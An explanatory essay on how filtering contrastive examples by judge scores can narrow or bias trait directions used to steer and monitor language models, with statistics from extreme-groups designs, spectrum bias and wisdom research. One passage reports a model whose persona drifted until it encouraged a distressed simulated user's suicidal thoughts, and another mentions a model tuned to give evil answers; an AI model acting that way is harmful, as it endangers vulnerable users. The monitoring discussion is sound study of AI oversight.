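# Filtering contrastive examples to clear-cut cases, and whether it narrows trait directions in language models

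## How a trait becomes a direction, and where examples are filtered

A trait direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers use to represent a trait of the model's behaviour, such as politeness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or wisdom. They usually find it by comparing the model's internal state on texts that show the trait and on texts that lack or oppose it. Many researchers first filter the texts, keeping only those that a second language model has scored clearly high or clearly low for the trait. This protects the direction from mislabelled examples, but it may also discard texts that show the trait faintly or in an unfamiliar form. For a trait as broad as wisdom, the remaining texts may be mostly stereotypical.

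### Activations, examples and judges

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Work on trait directions makes the simplifying assumption that, at some layer, responses showing a trait lie further along one such arrow than responses without it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) relied on this assumption in *The Assistant Axis*, a study of the characters that models can play, but said it was likely flawed for something as complex as a model's default persona.

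The two sets of texts are the contrastive examples. People who sort texts into these sets are called raters, but when there are thousands of responses, the sorter is usually a judge, a language model instructed to score how strongly a text shows the trait. Label noise occurs when a mistaken score puts a text in the wrong set.

### The recipe

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 as "persona vectors", and later teams have kept its main steps. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) gives exact numbers for its version. The team wanted directions for 20 traits typical of AI assistants, including *cooperative*, *patient*, *polite* and *rational*, to compare with a direction for the role of the user.

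Making a trait direction starts with a short description of the trait. *Patient*, for instance, means putting up with delay, repetition or frustration without visible upset. Some teams also describe the opposite end. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), an inventory of 53 traits, describes the low end of patience in a schoolteacher as abruptness and pushing ahead too quickly.

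A language model uses the description to write five pairs of opposed instructions and 40 questions. In the example pair that Lu and colleagues used for *impolite*, one instruction is for the model to be harsh and not soften its language, and the other is for it to stay respectful even when giving its true opinion. Their prompt requires each pair to capture a different aspect of the trait. The questions must give the trait a chance to appear without naming it.

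The model under study then answers every question under every instruction. Jeong and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, answer each question twice under each instruction. With five pairs of instructions and 40 questions, this produced 800 candidate responses per trait, or 16,000 for all 20 traits.

A judge model, here GPT 5 Mini, scores each response from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100 (a strong showing) and treats refusals separately. This step matters because models do not always follow instructions. In one extreme case, Zeng and colleagues gave an instruction to be evil to a model fine-tuned to have few scruples. Its responses averaged 55.59 on the evil scale with a spread of 41.02, compared with an average of 3.79 under the opposite instruction. A spread that wide on a 100-point scale means that many responses scored near one end or the other, so using the instruction as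 the label would count many harmless answers as evil.

Jeong and colleagues then filtered the examples, keeping only pairs of positive and negative responses whose scores differed by at least 50 points, and required at least 10 such pairs for every trait. Lu and colleagues had applied the same two thresholds to a list of 240 traits earlier in the year, though they describe the rule as deciding which traits to keep.

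What remains is a subtraction. Let D⁺ be the positive responses that survive, D⁻ the negative ones, and h(x) the model's activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of response x. The trait direction v is the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

In two dimensions, if positive responses average (3, 1) and negative ones average (1, 1), the direction is the difference, (2, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same in both averages. Using the same questions for both sets should make shared features, such as the topic, cancel in the same way. Anything that differs on average stays in the direction, whether or not it belongs to the trait.

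Researchers mainly use the direction for steering and monitoring. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Zeng and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 2.5. In monitoring, they measure how far the activations lie along the direction without changing them. Lu and colleagues did this with a direction that runs from role-played characters towards the model's default assistant persona. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, the activations of Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end turn by turn, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

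### What the 50-point rule keeps

An extremity filter keeps very high and very low scores and drops the middle. The 50-point rule is a fairly soft one, because it drops only some of the middle scores. Scores run from 0 to 100, so a gap of at least 50 requires the positive response to score at least 50 and its negative partner at most 50. Within those limits, whether a response is kept depends on its partner's score. A positive response at 60 is kept if its partner scores 10 but dropped if its partner scores 11, while a positive response at 95 is kept with any partner scoring up to 45.

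Other teams use different thresholds. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in the writing and marking of short answers, required responses to score at least 50 for both the trait and coherence, with no required gap.

The 50-point rule kept 6,370 pairs across the 20 assistant traits. Jeong and colleagues do not state how they matched responses, but if they used each response at most once, 8,000 pairs were possible and the filter kept about 80% of them. The filter may therefore discard relatively few pairs for traits like *polite*, presumably because a model that follows opposed instructions produces clearly opposed answers.

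Discarding some examples is reasonable because harmless answers in an "evil" set pull the two averages together and weaken the contrast. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), keeping only stable examples of a reasoning behaviour raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 42.6% to 49.6%, but a stricter cut-off left too few examples.

A middling score can have more than one cause. A response to the instruction "be polite" may score 55 because the model only partly followed the instruction, or because the response is polite in a way the judge barely detects. The filter discards both kinds of response, so we need to know which true examples it removes along with the label noise.

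Suppose that 60 of 100 polite replies to a customer contain explicit courtesies, such as thanks and apologies, and score 90. The other 40 tactfully leave the customer's own mistake unmentioned and score 60. The rude replies all score 20. A filter that requires a 50-point gap keeps the courteous replies and removes the tactful ones, which fall ten points short. Tactful replies made up 40% of the positive average before filtering, but none of it afterwards, so subtracting the rude average now yields a direction for courtesies. This is narrowing, a shift of the trait direction towards some kinds of example at the expense of others. Coverage measures how many of the kinds of example that belong to the trait are present in the data, or detectable with the direction.

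The filter narrows a direction in this way only if some kinds of example score lower than others. If tactful replies and courtesies had the same spread of scores, the filter would remove the same share of each and leave the mix unchanged. It could still rotate the direction if activations vary with the strength of the trait as well as its kind. Whether real traits meet the condition is an empirical question, and no step in the recipe would reveal the answer. The five instruction pairs are meant to bring in different aspects of the trait, but the minimum of ten selected pairs applies to the trait as a whole. A single instruction pair yields 80 positive and 80 negative responses, so it could meet the minimum alone even if the filter removed every response from the other four.

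A trait can also lose variety at steps other than the filter. In the version Lu and colleagues published, a single request to one language model produces the instructions, the questions and the judge's scoring prompt. If that model overlooks a kind of politeness, few responses will show it, and the judge will have no guidance to look for it. Showing that the filter narrowed a direction therefore requires building a second direction from the same responses without the filter and comparing the two.

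### Extreme, confident and agreed

"Clear-cut" can mean that the score is extreme, that the judge's stated confidence is high, or that several judges agree. Researchers filter on all three, and they are easy to confuse, as if a score of 95 implied high confidence or agreement among judges. An invented set of replies to a customer who has complained twice, scored for politeness, shows how the three can differ.

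| Reply | Judge A's score | Judge A's confidence | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your wisdom humbles us, sir, as ever." | 95 | Low | 10 |
| "Form's on page 12." | 50 | High | 15 |
| "You may want to read that page again." | 55 | Low | 55 |

The first reply has an extreme score but lacks confidence and agreement. Judge A rates it as very polite but suspects sarcasm, and Judge B is convinced it is sarcastic. Judge A is certain that the second reply is half polite because it is helpful but curt, while Judge B finds it plainly rude. The judges agree on a middling score for the third, but Judge A has little confidence in that score because so much depends on tone. An extremity filter that used only Judge A's scores would keep just the first reply and label it polite, which is probably a mistake. Averaging the two judges' scores would give that reply 52.5, making a sharp disagreement look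 like a middling example.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) distinguished confidence from degree of similarity. Annotators chose which of two stories was closer to a third and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5, under instructions that this rating should not measure how similar the stories were. A GPT-5 judge did the same task. It matched the annotators on 92.8% of the 69 comparisons where it gave its top confidence rating, but did about as well as chance where it gave a 2 or a 3. Its stated confidence was therefore informative, but the researchers warned that keeping only the top-rated comparisons would probably tilt the data towards easier ones, a concern similar to the one about extremity filters.

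An agreement filter keeps only the examples that get the same verdict from several judges or raters, so its results can depend on what the judges are asked. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a set of response pairs chosen because judges disagreed about which response was better overall, so agreement among 21 judges on that question was low, at 49.8%. On single attributes of the same pairs, agreement was 84.3%. A filter could therefore reject a text when judges are asked "is this wise?" and keep it when they are asked "does this admit uncertainty?"

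Models can also agree with one another and still disagree with people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five model judges and three human raters score answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.356 and the humans' at 0.357, but judges and humans correlated at only 0.207. Most of that gap closed on a criterion with checkable requirements. Broad evaluative traits seem more like acceptability than like the checkable criterion, so a panel of models may well agree on a text for reasons that people would not share.

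### Why steering and monitoring need different coverage

How much narrowing matters depends on how the direction is used. Someone steering a model towards politeness chooses when to apply the direction, and needs the output to become more polite. A direction for courtesies can do that by making the model say thank you much more often. The model may be no more tactful than before, which is a poor result if tact was the goal, but the steering still has roughly the right kind of effect.

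A monitor has to handle whatever texts arrive. It will miss any kind of example that the direction does not pick up, possibly systematically. The negative examples need to be varied too, since a politeness monitor whose only negative examples were flagrantly rude may misjudge flattery. Ordinary traffic also contains many middling cases, so a monitor tested only on examples that passed an extremity filter faces an easier task than it will in use.

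The best direction for detecting a trait can differ from the best direction for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared the difference of means with probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from the activations. They measured detection as the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, so guessing would give 50%. The best probes reached 96 to 98%, and the difference of means reached 60 to 89%. For truthfulness, however, the difference of means was better at steering. At an equal side effect on unrelated text, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did.

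Their probes start from the difference of means and correct it for the way examples vary within each set:

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v$$

Here Σ describes the variation within the sets, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls the size of the correction; as λ grows, w approaches the plain difference of means. The correction gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker did not divide their examples into kinds, so their figures do not measure coverage. However, their formula gives an extremity filter a second way to affect a monitor. Steering with the difference of means uses only the two averages, whereas a probe of this type also uses the variation within each set, and the filter can change both.

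## Studying only high and low scorers: what the statistics show

In psychology's extreme groups design, a researcher measures many people on one variable, such as anxiety, keeps only the highest and lowest scorers, and compares the two groups on a second variable. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, trace the design to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 picked the five most and six least intelligent children from a class of 32 and compared them on a battery of mental tests. Much of what statisticians have since learned about the design applies to trait directions, with the judge's score as the first variable and the model's activations as the second.

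### Why psychologists dropped the middle

Researchers originally studied only high and low scorers to save money. A questionnaire is cheap, while the second measurement may be a clinical interview or a brain scan. In *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, De Haas (2018) simulated a study that screens 180 people with a behavioural test and scans only the 30 with the most extreme scores. This design had about the same power (the chance of detecting a real effect) as scanning 100 people chosen at random. Expanding a study of 30 randomly chosen people would cost €1,200 for the extra screening or €22,680 for the extra scans.

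Moving the cut-offs outwards makes the high and low groups more different but leaves fewer people in each. Feldt (1961), in *The use of extreme groups*, worked out the best compromise for a test that compares the two group averages. Fowler (1992), in *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*, reports Feldt's result: each group should contain 27% of the people when the two variables correlate at 0.10, and 23% when they correlate at 0.80.

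The 27% figure follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of people in each tail of a normal distribution, z the cut-off in standard deviations, and φ(z) the height of the bell curve at that point. People in the top tail score φ(z)/p standard deviations above the average, so the gap between the groups is proportional to φ(z)/p. The chance error in that gap is proportional to 1/√p. Dividing the gap by its error gives

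$$\frac{\varphi(z)/p}{1/\sqrt{p}} = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\sqrt{p}}$$

which is largest when p is about 0.27. The same formula shows how much information each way of using the scores extracts. In the table, 81% means that the method is as precise as fitting a line to a random 81% of the examples. The figures assume normal scores and a weak relationship.

| Use of the scores | Examples used | Information extracted |
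|---|---|---|
| Split at the midpoint and compare the halves | 100% | 64% |
| Compare the top and bottom 27% | 54% | 81% |
| Compare the top and bottom 10% | 20% | 62% |
| Fit a line through every score | 100% | 100% |

These numbers are consistent with the advice of both Fowler and Preacher and colleagues, who compare the use of outer groups with different alternatives. Fowler recommends comparing the outer quarters rather than splitting everyone at the midpoint, even though this throws away half the data. Preacher and colleagues warn that a researcher who already has data on everyone loses power by deleting the middle instead of using every score.

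Researchers who build trait directions already have all the model's responses, and reading the activations takes little compute, so they don't need to drop middle-scoring responses to save on measurement. But a difference of means ignores how high each response scores within the high or low set, so dropping the middle can make the estimate more precise. Fitting a line from scores to activations would be more precise still.

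The size of that gain depends on how the scores are spread. If opposed instructions produce two tight clusters, one near 0 and one near 100, there are few middle scores to drop. Fowler simulated nine shapes of distribution and found that the best cut-off was close to 27% for all except a flat one. He also describes a 1954 test of an anxiety questionnaire on 93 people whose scores were skewed. Comparing the top and bottom 27% gave a result short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.083), but comparing the top and bottom 13% gave p = 0.001. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the data could have reported either a significant or a non-significant result.

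### What dropping the middle distorts

Suppose each extra point of anxiety goes with two extra heartbeats a minute. Calm and very anxious people will show the same two beats per point, so studying only them leaves the slope unchanged, as Preacher (2015) confirms in *Extreme Groups Designs*. But it inflates the correlation, which depends on how widely the scores are spread, because removing the middle scorers increases that spread. Hauner, Zinbarg and Revelle (2013), in *A latent variable model approach to estimating systematic bias*, put the inflation in Preacher and colleagues' simulations at between 0 and about 0.13, depending on the true correlation and the cut-offs, with the greatest inflation for correlations near 0.5.

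The inflation can mislead comparisons across studies. Pustejovsky (2013), in *Converting from d to r to z*, discusses an experiment on working memory and damages awarded in imaginary court cases. The experimenters tested 138 people and kept the top and bottom quarters, whose average awards differed by 1.02 standard deviations. The usual conversion for two ordinary groups gives a correlation of 0.45. But if memory scores are normally distributed, a correlation of about 0.38 across the full range would produce this difference.

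Cut-offs need not be symmetric. Fisher, Guha and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme-groups designs in studies of dimensional phenomena*, observe that extreme groups are common in research on mental illness, where a diagnosis often defines the groups. A diagnosis may pick out a small tail of severe cases, which researchers then compare with a much broader healthy group. The effect on the correlation then depends on how many people come from each side. If two normally distributed variables have a true correlation of 0.30, comparing the top and bottom quarters gives a correlation of 0.39. Comparing the top tenth with the bottom half gives 0.33 if the researcher keeps everyone in both groups, and 0.40 if the researcher recruits equal numbers.

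In work on trait directions, the counterpart of the correlation is any measure of how cleanly a direction separates the two sets of responses. Such a measure usually improves when a filter removes the middling responses, even if the direction is no better, so better separation on the filtered examples is not evidence that the filter helped.

Keeping only high and low scorers raised reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, when Preacher and colleagues tested it on a model questionnaire of 15 yes-or-no items. The increase came from putting two distant groups together, which adds real differences between people, rather than from removing bad measurements. Researchers often defend the filter on the ground that middling scores are unreliable, but reliability was 0.42 within the middle half and only 0.35 within each outer quarter. It was 0.81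 for everyone and 0.88 when the two outer quarters were pooled.

Middle scores were measured better than extreme ones because most items were of medium difficulty, and such items are best at distinguishing between people with middle scores. Only a questionnaire with almost only very easy and very hard items would reverse the pattern. A judge model might resemble that unusual questionnaire if its instructions describe scores of 0 and 100 in detail but don't describe 50. The questionnaire results can't show whether it does, but it is wrong to assume that a score of 55 is a worse measurement than a score of 95.

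A better defence of the filter is that it reduces labelling errors. Near the midpoint, a small error in the score can put an example in the wrong set. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people taking the same test twice, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two results. Of the 500 people in the outer quarters the first time, only 69% were in the same quarter the second time, but just one had moved to the opposite quarter. With a split at the midpoint, about 20% of the 1,000 would have changed sides. An extremity filter is therefore very good at avoiding confusion between high and low, at least when the errors are random, even though it is a poor way to find people who are reliably extreme.

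The last distortion is that, with only two distant groups, every relationship looks like a straight line. Feldt himself advised using the design "only when the assumption of linearity is strongly tenable". De Haas concedes the point and suggests that researchers who want to tell a straight line from a curve choose people spread as evenly as possible over the range of scores. In his simulations, this identified the right shape more often than random sampling did.

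A compromise is to take extra cases from the extremes and keep some from the middle. Hauner and colleagues simulated studies that were four or eight times as likely to select someone from the top quarter as someone from any other quarter. The estimated effects shrank slightly as the imbalance grew, but too little to matter in most behavioural research. Someone choosing contrastive examples could do the same by favouring clear responses while still including some less clear ones.

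### What a filter does to a difference of means

A correlation is one number, so filtering can only make it larger or smaller. Filtering can also rotate a trait direction, which is how it narrows the direction. Whether the direction rotates depends on what the filter removes.

**(a) Random label errors shorten the direction but do not turn it.** Let μ⁺ be the average activations of responses that truly show the trait, and μ⁻ the average for responses that truly lack it. Suppose a judge makes mistakes at random, so that a share η of each set belongs in the other. The positive set then averages (1 − η)μ⁺ + ημ⁻, and the negative set averages (1 − η)μ⁻ + ημ⁺. Subtracting one from the other gives

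$$v = (1-2\eta)\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

With 10% of each set mislabelled, the earlier averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) become (2.8, 1) and (1.2, 1), and the direction changes from (2, 0) to (1.6, 0). It is a fifth shorter but points the same way. If the two sets have different error rates, the direction's length is multiplied by one minus the sum of those rates. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) describes the same shrinkage in studies of people, where errors in the measure that defines the groups put some people in the wrong group, which reduces the difference between the groups on everything else.

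A shorter vector is more likely to point the wrong way by chance. With a limited number of examples, each average is slightly off in a random direction, and this error does not shrink along with the signal. The shorter length is not a problem in itself, since anyone steering with the vector can scale it up.

Precision grows with the number of examples and with the square of the vector's length. A filter that removes every mislabelled example and changes nothing else therefore improves precision only if it keeps more than (1 − 2η)² of the data, where η is the share of labels that are wrong. That threshold is 64% when 10% of labels are wrong and 81% when 5% are wrong. By this rough standard, the 50-point rule, which may have kept about 80% of the pairs, would improve precision if more than about 5% of the labels were wrong.

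**(b) If activations change in a straight line with the score, the cut-off does not matter.** Suppose that responses with score s have average activations a + bs, where a and b are fixed vectors. Any set chosen by score alone then averages a plus b times its average score, so the difference of means is

$$v = b\,(\bar{s}^{+} - \bar{s}^{-})$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average scores of the positive and negative sets. If the sets average 70 and 30, the direction is 40b. If a stricter filter moves the averages to 90 and 10, the direction is 80b, which is twice as long and points the same way. The cut-offs can be asymmetric, and the rule can depend on both scores in a pair, as the 50-point rule does. This is the same fact as the unbiased slope in the extreme groups design, with a vector in place of a single number.

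The result also covers the probes that Sadeghi and Becker used, which correct the difference of means for variation within each set. When activations change linearly with the score and their remaining variation is the same at every score, a cut-off changes the variation within the sets only along b. The correction then changes the probe's length but not its direction. Random label errors add variation only along μ⁺ − μ⁻, so they do not change the probe's direction either.

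**(c) Filtering turns the direction if the relationship between score and activation is curved, or if the filter removes some kinds of example more than others.** For example, four equal groups of responses might score 10, 40, 60 and 90. One activation rises steadily with the score, with values of 1, 4, 6 and 9. Another tracks an ornate style that appears only in the top group, so its values are 0, 0, 0 and 6. The two high groups average (7.5, 3) and the two low groups average (2.5, 0), so the direction is the difference, (5, 3). Keeping only the groups at 10 and 90 gives (8, 6), which is turned about 6 degrees towards ornateness.

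Asymmetric cut-offs can turn a direction that symmetric ones would not. Suppose s is a normally distributed score, measured in standard deviations from its average, and the straight line gains a term cs² to represent activation that is high at both ends of the scale. Symmetric cut-offs cancel this term because the average of s² is the same in both tails. If the positive set is the top tenth and the negative set is the bottom half, the averages of s² are 3.25 and 1.00, so part of c stays in the direction. If c is perpendicular to the line's slope b and a fifth as long, the direction turns by 10 degrees. The risk is greatest when a team accepts only outstanding positive examples but almost anything as a negative one.

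Researchers can check for curvature before they discard any responses. They can divide the responses into low, middle and high scorers, then subtract the low group's average activation from the middle group's, and the middle group's from the high group's. If activations follow a straight line as scores rise, the two differences are parallel, apart from chance error. If the differences point in clearly different directions, the choice of cut-off affects the trait direction.

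The other route to a turn is the one in the politeness example, where the filter kept the courteous replies and removed the tactful ones. In general, suppose that kind k makes up a share wₖ of the positive set, and that its average activations differ from the negative average by dₖ. The trait direction is the weighted sum of these differences. If the filter keeps a share rₖ of each kind, the direction becomes

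$$v' = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k d_k}{\sum_k w_k r_k}$$

If these shares differ, the direction shifts towards the kinds of example that pass most often, unless the new mix happens to give the same direction. An agreement filter can have the same effect, because judges may agree more often about some kinds than others. Tactful replies that divide the judges would count for less in the direction, even if every judge who recognised the tact gave them 95. Wisdom is likely to be affected, because it has several kinds of good example.

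Result (a) also fails when the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a share η of the positive set consists of sarcastic flattery that the judge takes for politeness, with average activations m. If the negative set is clean, the direction becomes

$$v = (1-\eta)\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-) + \eta\,(m - \mu^-)$$

The second term pulls the direction towards flattery. An extremity filter will not remove the flattering examples if the judge gives them 95, and it may increase their influence. If 5 of 100 positive examples are flattery, and the filter discards 40 sincere replies with middling scores, flattery's share rises from 5% to 8.3%. Scoring each text twice with the same judge would not expose the mistake, because the judge would probably repeat it.

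The filter mostly improves precision, but it may also bias the direction. A team that wants more precision can instead have the model write more responses, since quadrupling the number of examples halves the chance error. Putting more responses through the same filter won't correct a bias, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same biased direction. The filter looks worthwhile for a narrow trait with one main kind of example and a noisy judge. For a broad trait, a team would want to know which kinds of example the filter removes before using it.

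### Tests that look too accurate

Even if filtering leaves the direction unchanged, testing on filtered examples can overstate its accuracy. If a monitor's readings correlate at 0.6 with how strongly texts show a trait, and both are normally distributed, the monitor places about 70% of all texts on the correct side of the midpoint. It gets 81% right among texts in the top and bottom quarters for the trait, but only 60% in the middle half. A team that tested it only on the clear cases would report 81% accuracy, though its accuracy across all texts is about 70%.

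Doctors know this problem as spectrum bias. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in a 1978 article on evaluating diagnostic tests. They argued that if the patients in a study cover too narrow a range of illness and health, a test can seem better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease. They gave two examples of tests that seemed promising at first but later disappointed. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, and the other used the dye nitro-blue tetrazolium to look for bacterial infection.

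Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale, such as blood sugar, and that every measurement contains some error. Errors change the diagnosis mainly for people close to the threshold, so a study with few such people will record few mistakes. In their simulations, a fifth of the population had the disease. The test detected 85% of the ill and correctly ruled out disease in 95% of the healthy when everyone's values followed a single bell curve. These figures rose to 98% and 99% when the values of the ill and the healthy formed two separate peaks.

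In their invented example, a family doctor reads two reports on a new test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic, and the test was right for 97% of each group. In the second, which covered the general population, the test detected 72% of infections and correctly cleared 92% of healthy people. Suppose that 100 of the doctor's next 1,000 patients with a cough or sore throat have a bacterial infection. On the first report's figures, the test will detect 97 of them and give 27 false positives. On the second report's figures, it will detect 72 and give 72 false positives, so only half of the positive results will be correct.

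The hospital study resembles the way researchers make contrastive examples. According to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, studies that recruit ill and healthy people separately tend to select more clear-cut cases than those seen in ordinary practice, because the researchers know from the start who is ill. A team that instructs a model to be polite or rude also knows in advance which trait each response is meant to show, and an extremity filter then removes most of the remaining doubtful cases.

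Researchers often measure a test's accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result among the ill by the odds among the healthy. In the family doctor's case, the ratio is about 1,045 in the hospital study and 30 in the general population, a 35-fold difference. Design flaws in real studies usually have a smaller effect. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Odds ratios were 1.4 times as high in studies that did not describe their patients as in studies that did (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.7). Lijmer and colleagues named unrepresentative patients as one of the two flaws most likely to exaggerate a test's accuracy.

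The size of the effect is uncertain for the most extreme design, which compares severe cases with healthy people, because few studies have used it and their results vary widely. The evidence that the effect exists is stronger. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that disease severity and the separate recruitment of ill and healthy people both affect measured accuracy. Across the sources of bias it covered, the effects were generally stronger on the share of ill people detected than on the share of healthy people cleared. If monitors behave similarly, a test on clear cases will mislead a team most about how many examples of the trait the monitor misses.

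The share of ill people in the study also matters. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test developed where a disease is common will typically detect a smaller share of cases where it is rare, though it will correctly clear a larger share of healthy people. Contrastive sets usually contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while a monitor may watch for something that appears in one conversation in a thousand. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing a test on one group of people and evaluating it on another, both drawn from the population in which it will be used. A monitor's test set would therefore be sampled from ordinary traffic, including middling texts, even if the team built the direction from clear cases alone.

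## Wisdom: a trait with several kinds of good example

A filter narrows a trait direction when some kinds of example score lower than others and also produce different activations. Wisdom is a likely case. Since the late 1970s, psychologists have asked people whom and what they consider wise, and have trained raters to score answers for wisdom. Their results suggest which kinds of example a wisdom direction would need to cover and which kinds might score highest.

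### Whom people call wise

Nic Weststrate, Michel Ferrari and Monika Ardelt asked 209 Canadians and Americans to name wise figures from history. The participants gave over 100 names, according to a press release on the study, *Psychologists uncover list of characteristics shared across cultures in N. America* (2016). Another 202 Americans then saw every possible pair of the most common names and rated how similar the two people were. The names formed three clusters: practical (Abraham Lincoln, Benjamin Franklin), philosophical (Socrates, King Solomon) and benevolent (Martin Luther King Jr., Mother Teresa).

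Practical wisdom accounted for 70% of the exemplars, benevolent wisdom for 32% and philosophical wisdom for 12%. (The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some figures counted towards more than one cluster.) Yet people often rated the benevolent and philosophical figures as wiser than the practical ones. If a judge scored responses in the same way, a high cut-off would remove more of the practical examples, even though they are the majority. This is only a hint about how a judge would behave, because people were rating figures such as Socrates rather than paragraphs of advice.

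In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) used ordinary people instead of famous ones. About 2,700 participants compared ten individuals, including a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 12-year-old and themselves. For each pair, they judged which person would be more likely to do each of 19 things, such as thinking logically or caring about others' feelings, when facing a hard choice with no clear right answer. They also rated how wise each person was.

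Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern. Reflective orientation covers logical thinking, self-control and the use of past experience. Socio-emotional awareness covers care for others' feelings, attention to their perspectives and recognition that one might be wrong. Wisdom ratings correlated at 0.47 with the first and only 0.23 with the second. Participants rated the scientist as wiser than the teacher, although they saw the two as about equally reflective and the teacher as more socio-emotionally aware. A judge that weighted the two dimensions in the same way would give its highest scores to calm analysis, and a filter would then remove more of the responses that are good because they are kind or humble.

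The two dimensions were also strongly correlated (0.69 across all participants, ranging from 0.33 in Morocco to 0.88 in India). Rudnev and colleagues attribute this partly to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression of someone raises every rating of them. Ratings of who was reflective were more similar across participants' regions (an average correlation of 0.97) than ratings of who was socio-emotionally aware (0.81). Filtering for agreement among raters from several cultures might therefore remove more examples of socio-emotional awareness.

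People also differ in what they mean by "wisdom". Glück and Bluck (2011) expected some people to define it mainly as knowledge and insight, and others to include compassion and concern for others. Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Laypeople's Conceptions of Wisdom and Its Development*, a summary of their study, reports that the ratings of 1,955 participants did divide into two conceptions. Both groups gave the most weight to knowledge and life experience, so they disagreed mainly about what else wisdom includes.

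Psychologists' tests of wisdom correlate only weakly with one another. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, gave four established measures to people whom others had nominated as wise and to a control group. Only two of the six correlations between measures exceeded 0.30. A factor analysis found three almost unrelated groups of items, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.17 between them. Still, the nominees outscored the controls on all four measures, so the tests had something in common.

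Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, compare this situation to the Indian story in which blind men each touch one part of an elephant and describe a different animal. They argue that the tests capture parts of a single complex trait, and that acting wisely requires both knowledge and qualities such as empathy and calm. On this view, the activations for different kinds of wise response might have a lot in common, though the low correlations between people's test scores suggest they might have little. The psychology can't show which is true, because correlations between test scores don't determine the angles between activation vectors, but it gives reason to work through both possibilities.

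Some kinds of wisdom are also hard to see in a single response. Glück and Weststrate list dozens of behaviours that ordinary people consider wise. Offering alternative solutions and seeking compromise are easy to spot in a text. Being willing to take time and knowing when not to give advice are much harder to spot, because a response that wisely withholds advice can look unhelpful. The choice of questions can also limit which kinds of wisdom appear. In 1990, Kramer proposed five functions of wisdom: advising others, solving one's own problems, leading institutions, reviewing one's life, and spiritual or philosophical reflection. If all 40 questions in the recipe asked for advice, the data would leave out most of these functions even before filtering.

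### How trained raters score wise answers

Paul Baltes and colleagues developed the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, the best-known test of wise thinking. Participants hear about a difficult problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately, and say aloud what one could consider and do. Ten trained raters, two for each of five criteria, then score the transcript from 1 to 7 on how similar it is to an ideal response.

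Glück and colleagues used this test with a question about people who realise they have not achieved what they once wanted. The paired raters agreed much more on some criteria than on others.

| Criterion | What it rewards | Correlation between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural knowledge | Knowing ways to handle life's problems | 0.72 |
| Factual knowledge | Knowing about people and their lives | 0.68 |
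| Value relativism | Accepting that people have different values | 0.61 |
| Uncertainty | Recognising and coping with what nobody can know | 0.53 |
| Lifespan contextualism | Considering a person's age and circumstances | 0.47 |

Raters agreed less than in earlier studies, and Glück and colleagues suspected that students make worse raters than middle-aged academics. The total over all ten ratings was more reliable, with an internal consistency of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a total can hide excellence in only some respects. A response that earned 7 for uncertainty and for context but 3 on the other criteria would average 4.6, well below a response that earned 6 throughout. An extremity filter applied to the total would be more likely to keep the second response. An agreement filter applied to each criterion would probably discard the most responses on context and uncertainty.

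Few answers came close to the ideal. The nominees averaged 3.17 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.07, and the controls averaged 2.62. If the nominees' scores were normally distributed, a cut-off of 5 would keep about 4% of their answers. A judge that gives many responses 90 out of 100 for wisdom is using either a more lenient standard than these raters did or a different one.

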